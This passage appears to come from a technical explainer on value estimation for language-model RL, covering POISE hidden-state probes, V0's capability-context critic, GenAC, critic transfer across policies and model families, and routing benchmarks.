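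### POISE: a probe that also reads a trial response

POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation) uses activations from a complete attempt as well as from the prompt. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, designed it to replace both PPO's critic and GRPO's large groups. Its probe takes three inputs, all of which the policy produces during training anyway:

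- the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt;
- the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the reasoning;
- three statistics of the token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each next token.

POISE feeds these inputs to a linear regression with a small penalty on large weights and limits the prediction to between 0 and 1.

A probe that trained on the result of the response it reads would learn to check that response, which is a different task from estimating the prompt's value. The target is therefore the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt:

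V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

In the running example, with three successes in ten attempts, the target is 2/9 when the probe reads a successful attempt and 3/9 when it reads a failed one. During reinforcement learning K is 2, so the target is the other response's outcome, 0 or 1. These targets are noisy but correct on average, so minimising squared error moves the probe's prediction towards the average value of prompts that produce similar activations and entropy.

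A linear probe can still memorise. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs and is fitted to a buffer of 4,096 recent examples, so it could in principle fit every target almost exactly. The buffer does limit how long the probe can retain what it memorised about a prompt, because it covers only a few training steps and a prompt's results have usually left it before the next pass through the problems.

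### Accuracy on withheld prompts

Choi and colleagues tested the probe on four policies and five datasets. For each combination they trained a new probe and a new critic on the same 4,096 examples. The critic was a copy of the policy that reads only the prompt. They trained all of its weights, except with GPT-OSS-120B, where memory limits allowed only a small adapter. They tested on 1,024 withheld prompts per dataset, or 13,492 examples for tool calling, and used the mean of eight rollouts as the reference value.

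The first table gives the correlation with the reference values, with the critic's figure before the probe's.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (maths) | 0.676 / 0.870 | 0.723 / 0.834 | 0.441 / 0.784 | 0.495 / 0.661 |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 0.384 / 0.609 | 0.586 / 0.829 | 0.457 / 0.814 | 0.531 / 0.806 |
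| AceCoder (coding) | 0.056 / 0.612 | 0.706 / 0.580 | 0.691 / 0.804 | 0.602 / 0.623 |
| ToolDial (tool calling) | 0.440 / 0.840 | 0.337 / 0.672 | 0.663 / 0.842 | 0.752 / 0.836 |
| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.150 / 0.642 | 0.545 / 0.557 | 0.716 / 0.596 | 0.341 / 0.671 |

The second gives the mean absolute error in the same order.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
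|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 0.262 / 0.141 | 0.127 / 0.123 | 0.300 / 0.191 | 0.241 / 0.206 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.393 / 0.231 | 0.251 / 0.151 | 0.270 / 0.164 | 0.219 / 0.166 |
| AceCoder | 0.499 / 0.234 | 0.135 / 0.196 | 0.229 / 0.173 | 0.222 / 0.233 |
| ToolDial | 0.303 / 0.188 | 0.201 / 0.122 | 0.194 / 0.153 | 0.191 / 0.179 |
| IF-RLVR | 0.350 / 0.195 | 0.101 / 0.171 | 0.155 / 0.191 | 0.281 / 0.190 |

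The probe has the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations and the lower error in 16. Some of the error is noise in the reference values, about 0.14 on average for prompts with a true rate of 0.5.

Every probe was tested on the same dataset and policy it was trained on. The results are evidence that probes generalise to new prompts and that the method works in several domains when the probe is refitted for each, but they don't show whether one probe transfers between domains.

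Some of the critics may also have had too little data. The Qwen3-4B critic's correlation of 0.056 on coding means that it had learned almost nothing useful from its 4,096 examples. When Choi and colleagues let the critic learn from all the rollouts collected so far during a training run, it became slightly more accurate than the probe. But this comparison used the prompts of the current training step. At 1,024 prompts per step, 100 steps go through the problem set about six times, so the critic could have remembered many of these prompts from earlier passes, while the probe's buffer had already dropped them.

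### How much the trial response contributes

The comparison isn't direct, because the probe reads a complete attempt while the critic reads only the prompt. Choi and colleagues also trained probes for Qwen3-4B on one kind of input at a time, again testing them on held-out DAPO-Math prompts.

| Input | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hidden states | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.132 | 0.821 |
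| Mean token entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Response length | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| Full probe | 0.126 | 0.838 |

Mean entropy, a single number, predicts the value much better than the prompt's whole hidden state. The probe's correlation with prompt states alone is also below the 0.676 that the full-size critic reached on the same dataset. The two experiments differ somewhat (the full probe scores 0.838 in one and 0.870 in the other), but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the probe's lead over the critic comes from seeing an attempt.

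The trial response's own reward is a useful baseline because the answer checker already supplies it. Hidden states and entropy should be credited only with the predictive accuracy they add to that reward. In the earlier example with four prompts and two checkpoints, the reward from one attempt has a correlation of 0.66 with the true value. The correlation would be higher on a dataset where the policy almost always solves some problems and almost always fails others.

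More complex probes did not clearly help. The best of seven neural networks lowered the error from 0.124 to 0.117, but none matched the linear probe's correlation of 0.834. This differs from the GPT-OSS-20B result above, perhaps because POISE reads the end of the reasoning, by which point much of the uncertainty about the attempt is gone.

### The cross-rollout rule

A baseline that reads the response it judges can bias the policy update, as explained earlier. POISE avoids this by sampling two independent responses to each prompt and swapping their predictions. If g is the probe and φ₁ and φ₂ are its inputs from the two responses, the baselines are

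b₁ = g(φ₂) and b₂ = g(φ₁)

Suppose the probe predicts 0.4 from the first response, which succeeds, and 0.2 from the second, which fails. After the swap, the advantages are 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Without it, they would be +0.6 and −0.2, because signs of success in a response would raise its own baseline and cancel part of its reward.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without the rule and averaged its scores on seven sets of competition problems. The average was 25.8% before training, 50.1% after training with the rule, and 40.7% after training without it.

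The two variants also differ in the number of rollouts per prompt. The full method uses two and the other uses one. The total number of rollouts per update is the same, so the variant without the rule sees twice as many different problems. According to Choi and colleagues' own analysis, this should help it. For a fixed baseline, they show that the noise in the average update ĝ is

Cov(ĝ) = Σ_w/B + (m/B)Σ_b

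where B is the total number of rollouts, m is the number per prompt, Σ_w is the variation among responses to the same prompt, and Σ_b is the variation between prompts. A smaller m reduces the second term, so the greater variety of problems can't easily explain the lower score.

But with one rollout per prompt, there is also no second result to use as a target, so the probe presumably has to train on the result of the response it reads. That would make it better at recognising success, so it would cancel even more of the reward. The 9.4-point gap probably reflects both this effect and the missing swap. An experiment could isolate the swap by keeping two rollouts and the same targets in both variants and changing only which response the probe reads.

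A third variant used only the prompt's hidden states, which removes the bias without a second rollout. It also did worse than the full method, so the full method's better predictions seem to justify covering fewer problems. With two rollouts and the swap, a probe that read only entropy led to a score of 46.3%, and one that read only the reasoning states led to 48.7%.

### POISE in full training runs

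POISE performed about as well as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and took less time. With Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 50.0% on average and DAPO 50.8%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they scored 30.3% and 29.6%. POISE reached similar performance in 36 hours instead of 49 with Qwen3-4B, and in 18 hours instead of 24 with the DeepSeek model. Much of the saving comes from not generating groups that would then be discarded.

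Choi and colleagues also compared POISE with PPO and a full-size critic on 17 benchmarks covering maths, code, logic and other subjects. With Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 58.1% and PPO 57.2%. With OLMo-3-7B, POISE scored 49.9% and PPO 49.3%. The Qwen lead depends heavily on logic, where POISE was almost nine points ahead. PPO did better in maths and code.

The probe's baseline reduced the variance of the advantages by about 30% compared with the raw rewards. In the four-prompt example, even a perfect prompt-level baseline would remove only 44% of the variance.

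### Why a probe stays with its model

A text-based critic takes the same kind of input whichever policy it judges. A probe takes its input from one model's hidden states, and the most obvious obstacle to using it on another model is that the hidden states can differ in size. POISE's probe has 5,123 inputs for Qwen3-4B and 3,075 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the weights of one don't fit the other.

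Having hidden states of the same size would not be enough for a probe to transfer between models. Suppose the first coordinate of one model's hidden state tracks difficulty and the second tracks text length, while another model has the two swapped. A probe that predicts success from the first coordinate in the first model would measure length in the second. More generally, if the second model's hidden states are a rotated copy of the first's, h′ = Qh, the probe's weights w have to become Qw to give the same output. Nothing makes separately trained models share coordinates, and their hidden states usually differ by more than a rotation.

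Models tuned from the same starting point may be more alike. Xu and colleagues compared two models that different teams had trained from Qwen-2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, and found that the positions of their value neurons overlapped more than expected by chance. However, they fitted a separate probe to each model, and two probes can use the same coordinates but weight them differently.

Even with identical hidden states, the old weights would predict the old policy's chance of success, so POISE refits its probe at every training step. Refitting can take little data. On TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the probe trained on all 48,540. A new policy therefore needs a few hundred or a few thousand of its own answers scored before the probe can make useful predictions.

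## Transfer to stronger and weaker policies

A probe must be refitted for each new model, but a critic that reads only text can take its input from any policy. The same prompt or prefix can have a different value under each policy, so the critic's ability to predict a policy's success depends on how much the text reveals about that policy.

### The limit for a critic that can't see the policy

Suppose a weak and a strong policy write the same prefix, after which the weak one always fails and the strong one always succeeds. The true values are 0 and 1, but a critic that receives only the prefix must give the same output for both. If the two policies are equally common, its best output is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 in each case. More training data or a larger critic would not reduce this error.

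The same reasoning covers any number of policies. If v(s) is the critic's output and V̄(s) is the average value of s over the policies that could have produced it, then

E[(v(s) − V^π(s))²] = (v(s) − V̄(s))² + Var[V^π(s)]

where the expectation and the variance are taken over policies. The critic can remove the first term by predicting the average, but the second term is a lower limit on its error. In the running example, where a weak policy solves the problem 3 times in 10 and a strong one 9 times in 10, the best single prediction is 0.6 and the limit is 0.09. The difficulty-only critic in the earlier example of four prompts and two checkpoints was already at its limit of 0.030.

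Published success rates give an idea of the limit in practice. Zhang and colleagues list the average success rates of 11 language models on 12 test sets. On AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems, the averages range from 0.23 to 0.74, with a variance of about 0.028. The limit for individual problems must be at least that high, because differences between models on single problems partly cancel in the average.

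Within-policy AUC has no such limit. The difficulty-only critic scored 0.875 in the four-prompt example without any information about the policy.

### The same derivation from a weak and a strong model

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with a problem about a complex number z for which z − 4/z is purely imaginary. The task is to find the smallest possible value of |z − 1 − i|, rounded to an integer. They compare a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one.

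Both models write z as x + iy, set the real part of z − 4/z to zero, and correctly find that z lies either on the imaginary axis or on the circle x² + y² = 4. The stronger model then identifies 1 + i as inside the circle, √2 from the centre, so the shortest distance from it to the circle is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The weaker model fails to determine whether the point is inside or outside. It switches to x = 2cos θ and y = 2sin θ, and makes mistakes while trying to minimise the resulting expression.

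Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared prefix at about 0 for the weaker model and about 1 for the stronger one. The example shows how two policies can diverge after the same correct start, but the values are rough because each is based on one line of reasoning, and the weaker model could also reach the right answer by luck. The closest point on the imaginary axis is at a distance of exactly 1, and 0.59 also rounds to 1, so a solution that left out the circle would still pass an answer check.

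### What a prefix can reveal about the policy

The two solutions in this example use the same mathematics but may be worded differently. With a longer prefix, a critic could infer which kind of policy wrote it from the many small choices of phrasing and method. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a common argument for leaving the policy out of the critic's input.

The strength of the argument depends on how well the prefix identifies the policy that generated it. Let p be the probability, given the prefix, that this was the strong policy. If the true values under the two policies are 0 and 1, the critic's expected squared error is at least p(1 − p). Suppose the two policies are equally common and each token is on average 1% likelier under the policy that generated it. After about 220 tokens, the prefix is nine times likelier under that policy, so p is 0.9 or 0.1 and the lower limit on the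 error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. After about 460 tokens, it is roughly 0.01. A critic would benefit only if it could detect these small differences in token probability.

Before the policy has written any of its response, p stays at 0.5 however good the critic is. The argument can therefore support a policy-blind critic for partly written responses, but not for V0's task of predicting success from the prompt alone.

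In *Lean and Mean*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a critic with elements of both positions. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a "global value model" once and then freezes it while the policy trains. They define its prediction as Q(τ, s, a), where s is the prefix, a is the next token and τ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. The sample is supposed to reveal traits such as style, correctness and expertise. In their analysis, however, they call the critic policy-agnostic. Their training procedure treats each question, answer and score as one trajectory, so the critic can apparently infer the policy's ability only from the current answer.

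DVPO matched or exceeded PPO on chat benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that its critic predicted each policy's success accurately. DVPO uses the critic's output, rescaled within each batch, as the advantage itself instead of subtracting it from a reward, so the critic works much like a reward model for individual tokens. Huang and colleagues note that a fixed critic may fail if the policy changes a lot.

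### Giving the policy to the critic

The direct way past the limit is to give the critic a description of the policy, d(π). The lowest possible error is then the average of

Var[V^π(s) | s, d(π)]

which is the variation in value among policies that have the same description. A description that separates strong policies from weak ones lowers the limit, and one that identifies the policy exactly lowers it to zero. The critic still has to learn how the description relates to success.

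In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) described the policy to the critic by giving it the policy's weights, θ, as an input. They tested three critics: V(θ) estimates the expected return from the start, V(s, θ) from a state, and Q(s, a, θ) from an action in a state. They pointed out that an ordinary critic forgets what it learned about old policies as it follows the current one, whereas a critic that takes θ as an input can learn from all of them. Early in training on a simple control problem, V(θ) was accurate only near the policies it had seen, but after 1,000 episodes its estimates were better over the whole range. None of the three critics worked on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to touch a target.

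Weights are an awkward way to describe a large policy network to a critic. A 4-billion-parameter policy would need 4 billion inputs, and reordering its hidden units would change those inputs without changing its behaviour. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) instead described a policy by its behaviour. They fed it a small set of artificial states and used its action probabilities in those states as a "fingerprint". The artificial states were learned along with the critic's weights, so training could find states in which good and bad policies act differently.

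Harb and colleagues trained a critic on CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The training set contained only randomly initialised policies, with average returns of at most 30 out of a possible 100. The researchers then adjusted new policies to raise the critic's predicted return, without any further play. When the critic received the policies' outputs on 20 artificial states, policies with a hidden layer reached nearly the maximum return. The method failed when the critic received these policies' flattened weights instead.

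This is an early case of transfer from weak policies to strong ones, but it doesn't show that the critic predicted the strong policies' returns accurately. The critic output probabilities over bins between the lowest and highest returns in its training data, so it could not predict a higher return. It only had to indicate which changes would improve a policy.

*What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) defines a critic V(s, π) and averages its training error over policies as well as states. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) combines parameter-based value functions with fingerprints, which makes the critic independent of the policy's architecture. Knowing how to act in only three learned states was enough for a new policy to learn optimal behaviour in the Swimmer task, and five were enough in Hopper. The paper notes that different policies may need different states.

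V0 applies the same principle to language models. It describes a policy by listing past problems and whether the policy solved each one. Unlike a fingerprint of actions, this list requires graded answers, but it records success directly.

### How V0 makes a prediction

V0 predicts the value of a new prompt in four steps:

1. It takes 256 past problems with the policy's results on them, each coded as 0 or 1. This is the capability context.
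2. A frozen text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns each past problem and the new prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. A trainable adapter converts each vector into 1,008 features. It has 168 learned query vectors, each of which extracts six features, and a small network that adjusts the query vectors to suit each prompt.
4. The 256 past problems become the rows of a table, with the features as columns and the result in a final column. The new prompt is an extra row with its result missing, and TabPFN fills in the probability of success.

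The adapter is needed because TabPFN is designed for tables in which each column has a consistent meaning, such as age or income. In a text embedding, properties such as topic and difficulty are spread across many coordinates. Zhang and colleagues intend each adapter feature to track one aspect of a problem, such as how much arithmetic it involves.

TabPFN approximates a Bayesian calculation. If M stands for a possible account of what the policy can do, x for the new prompt and C for the context, the prediction is

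P(r = 1 | x, C) = ∫ P(r = 1 | x, M) P(M | C) dM

V0 relies more on accounts of the policy that fit its record well. If the policy has solved most of the algebra problems in the context and failed most of the geometry problems, the prediction for a new geometry problem should be low. When the policy changes, only the context has to change, and V0's weights stay the same. A batch of eight prompts takes about 600 milliseconds.

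V0 is easier to move between models than a probe. Both need a few hundred graded answers from the new policy, but V0 takes them as input, while a probe's weights have to be refitted to them.

### A loss that ignores the policy's overall strength

To counter the context shortcut, in which a critic learns only how strong each policy is, Zhang and colleagues use a loss that compares two prompts for the same policy, one solved (x₁) and one failed (x₂):

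L_rank = −log σ(s(x₁, C) − s(x₂, C))

Here s is the critic's score before σ converts it into a probability. The loss is small when the solved prompt has a much higher score than the failed one. If the critic adds an amount b(C) to every score for a policy, the difference becomes

[s(x₁, C) + b(C)] − [s(x₂, C) + b(C)] = s(x₁, C) − s(x₂, C)

so a policy-wide bias has no effect on the loss or its gradient. A critic that outputs only the policy's average gives both prompts the same score and gains nothing.

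Because of this cancellation, the ranking loss also can't correct the overall level of the critic's scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but raise a predicted probability of 0.3 to 0.98. V0 therefore trains on a weighted sum of the ranking loss (0.25) and a cross-entropy loss (0.75) that compares the predicted probabilities with the policy's results. The cross-entropy loss still favours a critic that predicts the policy's average result accurately, as it should.

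The ranking loss doesn't discourage memorisation of prompts. If the critic adds a stored difficulty d(x) to each score, the difference between the two prompts' scores changes by d(x₁) − d(x₂), so the critic can lower this loss on its training data by memorising which problems are hard.

### What the ablations reveal

Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of the loss and the adapter. The final design scored about the same in these tests as under the strict split.

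| Version of V0 | Within-policy AUC | Cross-checkpoint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final design | 0.705 | 0.839 |
| Cross-entropy loss only | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking within each policy only | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Ranking within and between policies | 0.621 | 0.848 |
| No adapter | 0.621 | 0.779 |
| Plain neural network as adapter | 0.618 | 0.835 |
| Multi-scale adapter | 0.589 | 0.861 |
| Query vectors not adjusted to the prompt | 0.674 | 0.782 |
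| Final adapter, TabPFN also trained | 0.594 | 0.822 |

Several versions compare checkpoints well but rank prompts poorly. The multi-scale adapter has the highest cross-checkpoint accuracy in the table but one of the lowest AUCs, as one would expect if its scores mostly reflect the policy's overall strength. Training TabPFN along with the adapter mainly weakens the critic's ability to judge new prompts. It lowers AUC by 0.111 but cross-checkpoint accuracy by only 0.017.

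The ranking loss matters less than expected from the theory. Cross-entropy alone gives an AUC of 0.686, so the shortcut did not stop the critic from learning to judge prompts. Adding the ranking loss raises the AUC by only 0.019. The ranking loss alone does much worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A simpler explanation for its low cross-checkpoint accuracy is that the loss does not tie one policy's scores to another's.

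### How many past results V0 needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of past results in the context.

| Number of past results | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-policy AUC | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Cross-checkpoint accuracy | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.856 |

With 32 results, V0 can often rank two checkpoints correctly but can barely separate easy prompts from hard ones. A short record is enough for a rough estimate of average success. If the true average is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.09 with 32 results and 0.03 with 256. Estimating success on a particular kind of problem requires a longer record, because only a few results are relevant to it.

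The low AUCs for short contexts are surprising because difficulty is partly shared between policies, so a critic that had learned to recognise hard problems from their text should rank prompts fairly well even with a very short context. V0 seems to store little general knowledge of difficulty in its adapter and to rely on the context instead. This would help it transfer to new policies, as long as the context is long enough.

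The jump in AUC between 128 and 256 results may have another cause. V0's standard training uses 256 results. If Zhang and colleagues tested that same model with shorter contexts instead of training a new one for each length, the unfamiliar length could explain part of the lower AUC. AUC was still rising at 512, so the main results may understate how well the design performs with a longer record.

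### V0 on later checkpoints and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between policies in two ways. They trained V0 on early checkpoints and had it predict the success of later ones, and they trained it on a weaker model and had it predict the success of a stronger one. They report that its AUC remained high and stable in both tests.

These results are encouraging, but AUC is the measure least affected by a change of policy. If mostly the same problems are hard for the weak and strong models, a critic could keep a high AUC without using the new policy's record. Calibration error would be more informative, because a critic that still predicted the weaker model's success rates would be too low on most prompts. V0 could also have relied on memorised prompt difficulties if it had already trained on the test prompts with the weaker model.

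Both tests also measure transfer from weaker policies to stronger ones. This is the direction that matters during training, when the policy usually improves, but a router also has to predict how much worse a small model will do.

### Routing among 11 models

Routing tests V0 on a wider range of policies. For each query, V0 makes a prediction for every available model, using that model's own context, and the query goes to the model with the highest prediction. To take cost into account, Zhang and colleagues replace each result r in the context with

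βr + (1 − β)(1 − c)

where c is the model's cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets the importance of accuracy. With β = 1 only accuracy counts. They kept the context problems separate from the test queries, and trained V0 on more than 200,000 additional results from a second problem set.

The 11 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On 12 test sets, V0 achieved better trade-offs between cost and accuracy than two earlier routers, EmbedLLM and Model-SAT. Nine of the 11 models were not among V0's original training policies, so the result is some evidence that V0 transfers to new models.

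However, none of the 11 models comes from a new model family. Nine are Qwen3 models, and the other two are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. V0's training policies were a Qwen3 model, a Qwen2.5 model and the smaller of the two DeepSeek models. *V0.5* expanded the training pool to base, instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, but stayed within the same families.

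The set of models also makes good routing easier than it sounds. The table lists the only four models for which no other model both used less compute and was more accurate on average, with compute measured as the number of tokens multiplied by a factor for model size.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.346 | 1,911 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.433 | 4,605 |
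| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.651 | 13,577 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 0.675 | 27,428 |

The two in the middle were V0's training policies. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the fleet, had an accuracy of only 0.455 at a cost of 105,111. A router could therefore do well by learning which few models have the best overall balance of accuracy and cost, without predicting success on individual queries.

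A useful baseline would be a router that picks at random between two of these models without reading the query. Choosing each of the last two half the time would give an accuracy of 0.663 at a cost of about 20,500. A router has to beat such mixtures to show it can tell which queries need the larger model. On some sets the usual order is reversed. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.740 on AMC 2023 and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.710, so always choosing the stronger model isn't the best strategy either.

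### A critic that is told the policy's size and success rate

In Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), Shan and colleagues describe the policy to the critic in words. This critic is the one from the earlier ranking test that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. Its instructions include the policy's size and average success rate, for example that an 8-billion-parameter model solves 29% of the problems in the dataset. Shan and colleagues then ask the critic to assess the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution, and look for progress or mistakes. The critic ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by 10. Rounding to these steps adds an error of at most 0.05.

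GenAC therefore uses both an explicit description of the policy and whatever the prefix reveals about it. Shan and colleagues also argue that reasoning in text lets the critic take more computational steps than a standard critic, which must produce a value in a single pass.

The critic trains in three stages. It first imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions. It then practises on a fixed policy, with a reward of

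1 − (r − v̂)²

where v̂ is its prediction and r is the policy's actual result. On average this reward is highest when v̂ equals the true value. If the true value is 0.3, predicting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and predicting 0.5 earns 0.75. In the last stage the critic and the policy train together, and the stated success rate follows a running average of recent rewards.

The table adds the remaining results to the mean squared errors given earlier for partial solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base.

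| Critic | With information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained as a critic | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained as a critic | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same after also training on actual results | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The information helps in every row. For GPT-5 the improvement is 0.035, but correcting a constant bias could account for all of it. If the estimates for GPT-5 were about 0.19 too high or too low on average, removing that shift would lower the squared error by the same amount. This correction requires only the average success rate, not a better understanding of which tasks are hard for GPT-5.

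The improvement is only 0.007 after training on actual results. All the results in this test came from one policy, so the stated size and success rate were presumably the same in every example. A trained critic can store constants like these in its weights. The ablation shows that the description helps, but not whether a critic trained on one policy would use a new description correctly for another. GenAC also still relies on training its critic alongside the policy to keep up with the policy's progress.

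Policies with the same size and average success can succeed on different problems. Suppose one 8-billion-parameter model solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems, while another of the same size does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, both models average 50%. A critic that sees only the prompt, the size and the average can do no better than predict 0.5 for either subject, which gives a squared error of 0.16 against the true success rate. V0 could distinguish the two models because its longer record pairs each result with the problem. A prefix could also help GenAC tell them apart, but only after the policy has begun to answer.

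### Step-level reward models on another model's solutions

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. People often use one to guide a search, in which a language model proposes several next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. Whether the reward model transfers to a new language model depends on where its training labels came from.

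Shan and colleagues distinguish labels written by people from labels estimated with rollouts. A human label usually records whether a step is correct, which doesn't depend on which model wrote it. This differs from a value, which measures a model's chance of finishing from that step. In the complex-number problem, every step the two models share is correct, but their chances of finishing are very different.

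A rollout label is a reference value for the policy that wrote the continuations. A critic trained on such labels reflects that policy's strengths and weaknesses, even when it scores text from another policy. If a prefix has a value of 0.3 under the labelling policy and 0.9 under the new one, a critic that reproduces the label exactly has a squared error of 0.36 on the new policy. A critic that predicts the average, 0.6, has a squared error of only 0.09 on each. The first error is four times the second for any two policies.

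A search only compares steps with each other, so a constant error would not harm it, but the ranking of the steps can also change. The invented numbers below are for two ways of continuing the complex-number problem.

| Next step | Strong policy succeeds | Weak policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare distances from the centre | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Substitute cosines and sines | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A critic trained on the strong policy scores the first step higher. Its scores are accurate for that policy, but using them to guide the weak policy halves the chance of success. A critic trained on the weak policy could be just as misleading for the strong one, by steering it towards a long routine calculation that it doesn't need.

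Huang and colleagues tested token-level predictions on answers from other sources. They took pairs of answers from the chat dataset UltraFeedback and counted how often a critic gave the better answer a higher average value. They compared a critic trained on other UltraFeedback answers, from a variety of models, with one that PPO had trained alongside a single policy.

| Critic and test set | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
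|---|---|---|
| DVPO critic, UltraFeedback | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| PPO critic, UltraFeedback | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| DVPO critic, HH-RLHF | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| PPO critic, HH-RLHF | 57.5% | 53.8% |

The DVPO critic is better throughout, which fits the idea that training on many policies helps. But it isn't clearly more robust, since its accuracy fell by 4.8 and 3.7 points on prompts from the second dataset, HH-RLHF, compared with 3.1 and 3.8 for the PPO critic. The test also measures whether a critic can identify the better finished answer, and the correct choice is the same whichever model wrote it, so it is closer to a test of a reward model than of a critic's ability to predict how a new policy will continue.

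### Holding out whole model families

A sound test of transfer between policies needs to control the prompts, the model families and the direction of the change in strength:

1. Group the policies by family, so that all sizes, versions and checkpoints of a model stay together. A model that learned from another family's outputs belongs with both. DeepSeek's Qwen models, for example, can't serve as a new family for a critic trained on Qwen.
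2. Divide the prompts as in the strict split, and use the same division for every policy.
3. Train the critic on weak policies from some families and test it on strong policies from another. Then reverse the direction.
4. Add a control in which the new family has about the same average success as the training policies, to separate the effect of a new family from that of a change in strength.

Transfer to stronger policies and transfer to weaker ones can fail for different reasons. A weak policy may fail every attempt at two hard problems that a strong policy solves 20% and 90% of the time. A critic trained on the weak policy's results has a target value of 0 for both problems, and so no evidence of which is harder. A critic trained on strong policies has no evidence of which easy problems are harder, because every attempt at them succeeds.

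The critic's squared error should be compared with the policy-blind limit on the same prompts. One way is to calculate

skill over a blind critic = 1 − (critic's squared error) / (average variance of the true value across policies)

A blind critic can't score above 0, even if it knows every prompt's average success. The original critic in the earlier four-prompt example had an error of 0.024 and a limit of 0.030, which gives a skill of about 0.2. Its skill against a constant prediction was 0.78, so most of its apparent accuracy came from knowing which prompts were hard. Noise in the reference values inflates the error and the variance, so the tester should subtract it from both.

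A further check is to swap contexts by giving the critic the record of a different policy with the same average success, then measuring how well it predicts the original policy's results. If the error rises, the critic must be using information about which problems the policy solved, whereas if the error hardly changes, it is using little more than the average.

The number of families limits how much such a test can establish. Policies from one family are likely to have similar strengths, so thousands of prompts and dozens of checkpoints from a single new family still count as only one case. With five families, the tester could hold out each in turn and report the five results separately, because an average could hide a family on which the critic fails.

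## Transfer to harder problems and other domains

A critic trained on one kind of problem may predict a policy's success well on similar problems but misjudge the same policy on harder versions or on problems from another subject. Tests often change difficulty and subject together, although the two changes affect a critic in different ways.

### What each change does to the true values

Harder problems push the true values towards 0 and, once success is rare, leave little variation between them. If a policy's average success on a test set is m, the variance of the true values is at most

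m(1 − m)

If a policy's average success rate on a test set is p, the variance of its success rates across problems is at most p(1 − p). The variance reaches this limit only when the policy always solves some problems and never solves the rest. The best constant prediction of the success rates is p, and its mean squared error equals this variance. That error can be as high as 0.25 when p is 0.5, but at most 0.0475 when p is 0.05. A critic can therefore have a low error on a hard test set just by predicting low values.

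A change of subject can raise or lower the policy's average success rate, and it also changes how the text relates to success. A critic trained on maths may have learned that its policy is bad at counting arrangements, which is no help with a question about reaction rates. The answer format also affects the chance that a guess is right. A policy that guesses on a question with four options has a value of 0.25. On AIME, an American exam that helps select olympiad candidates, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess almost always fails.

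The table gives average success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for four of the models in V0's routing test. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.558 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.110 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.657 | 0.093 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.856 | 0.287 | 0.270 | 0.418 |
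| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 0.884 | 0.343 | 0.307 | 0.469 |

GPQA is much harder for these models than MATH500, so moving from ordinary maths problems to GPQA changes both the subject and the difficulty. To separate the two effects, a tester could choose science questions on which the policy's success rates have a similar distribution to those on the original maths problems, and run a separate test on harder maths problems.

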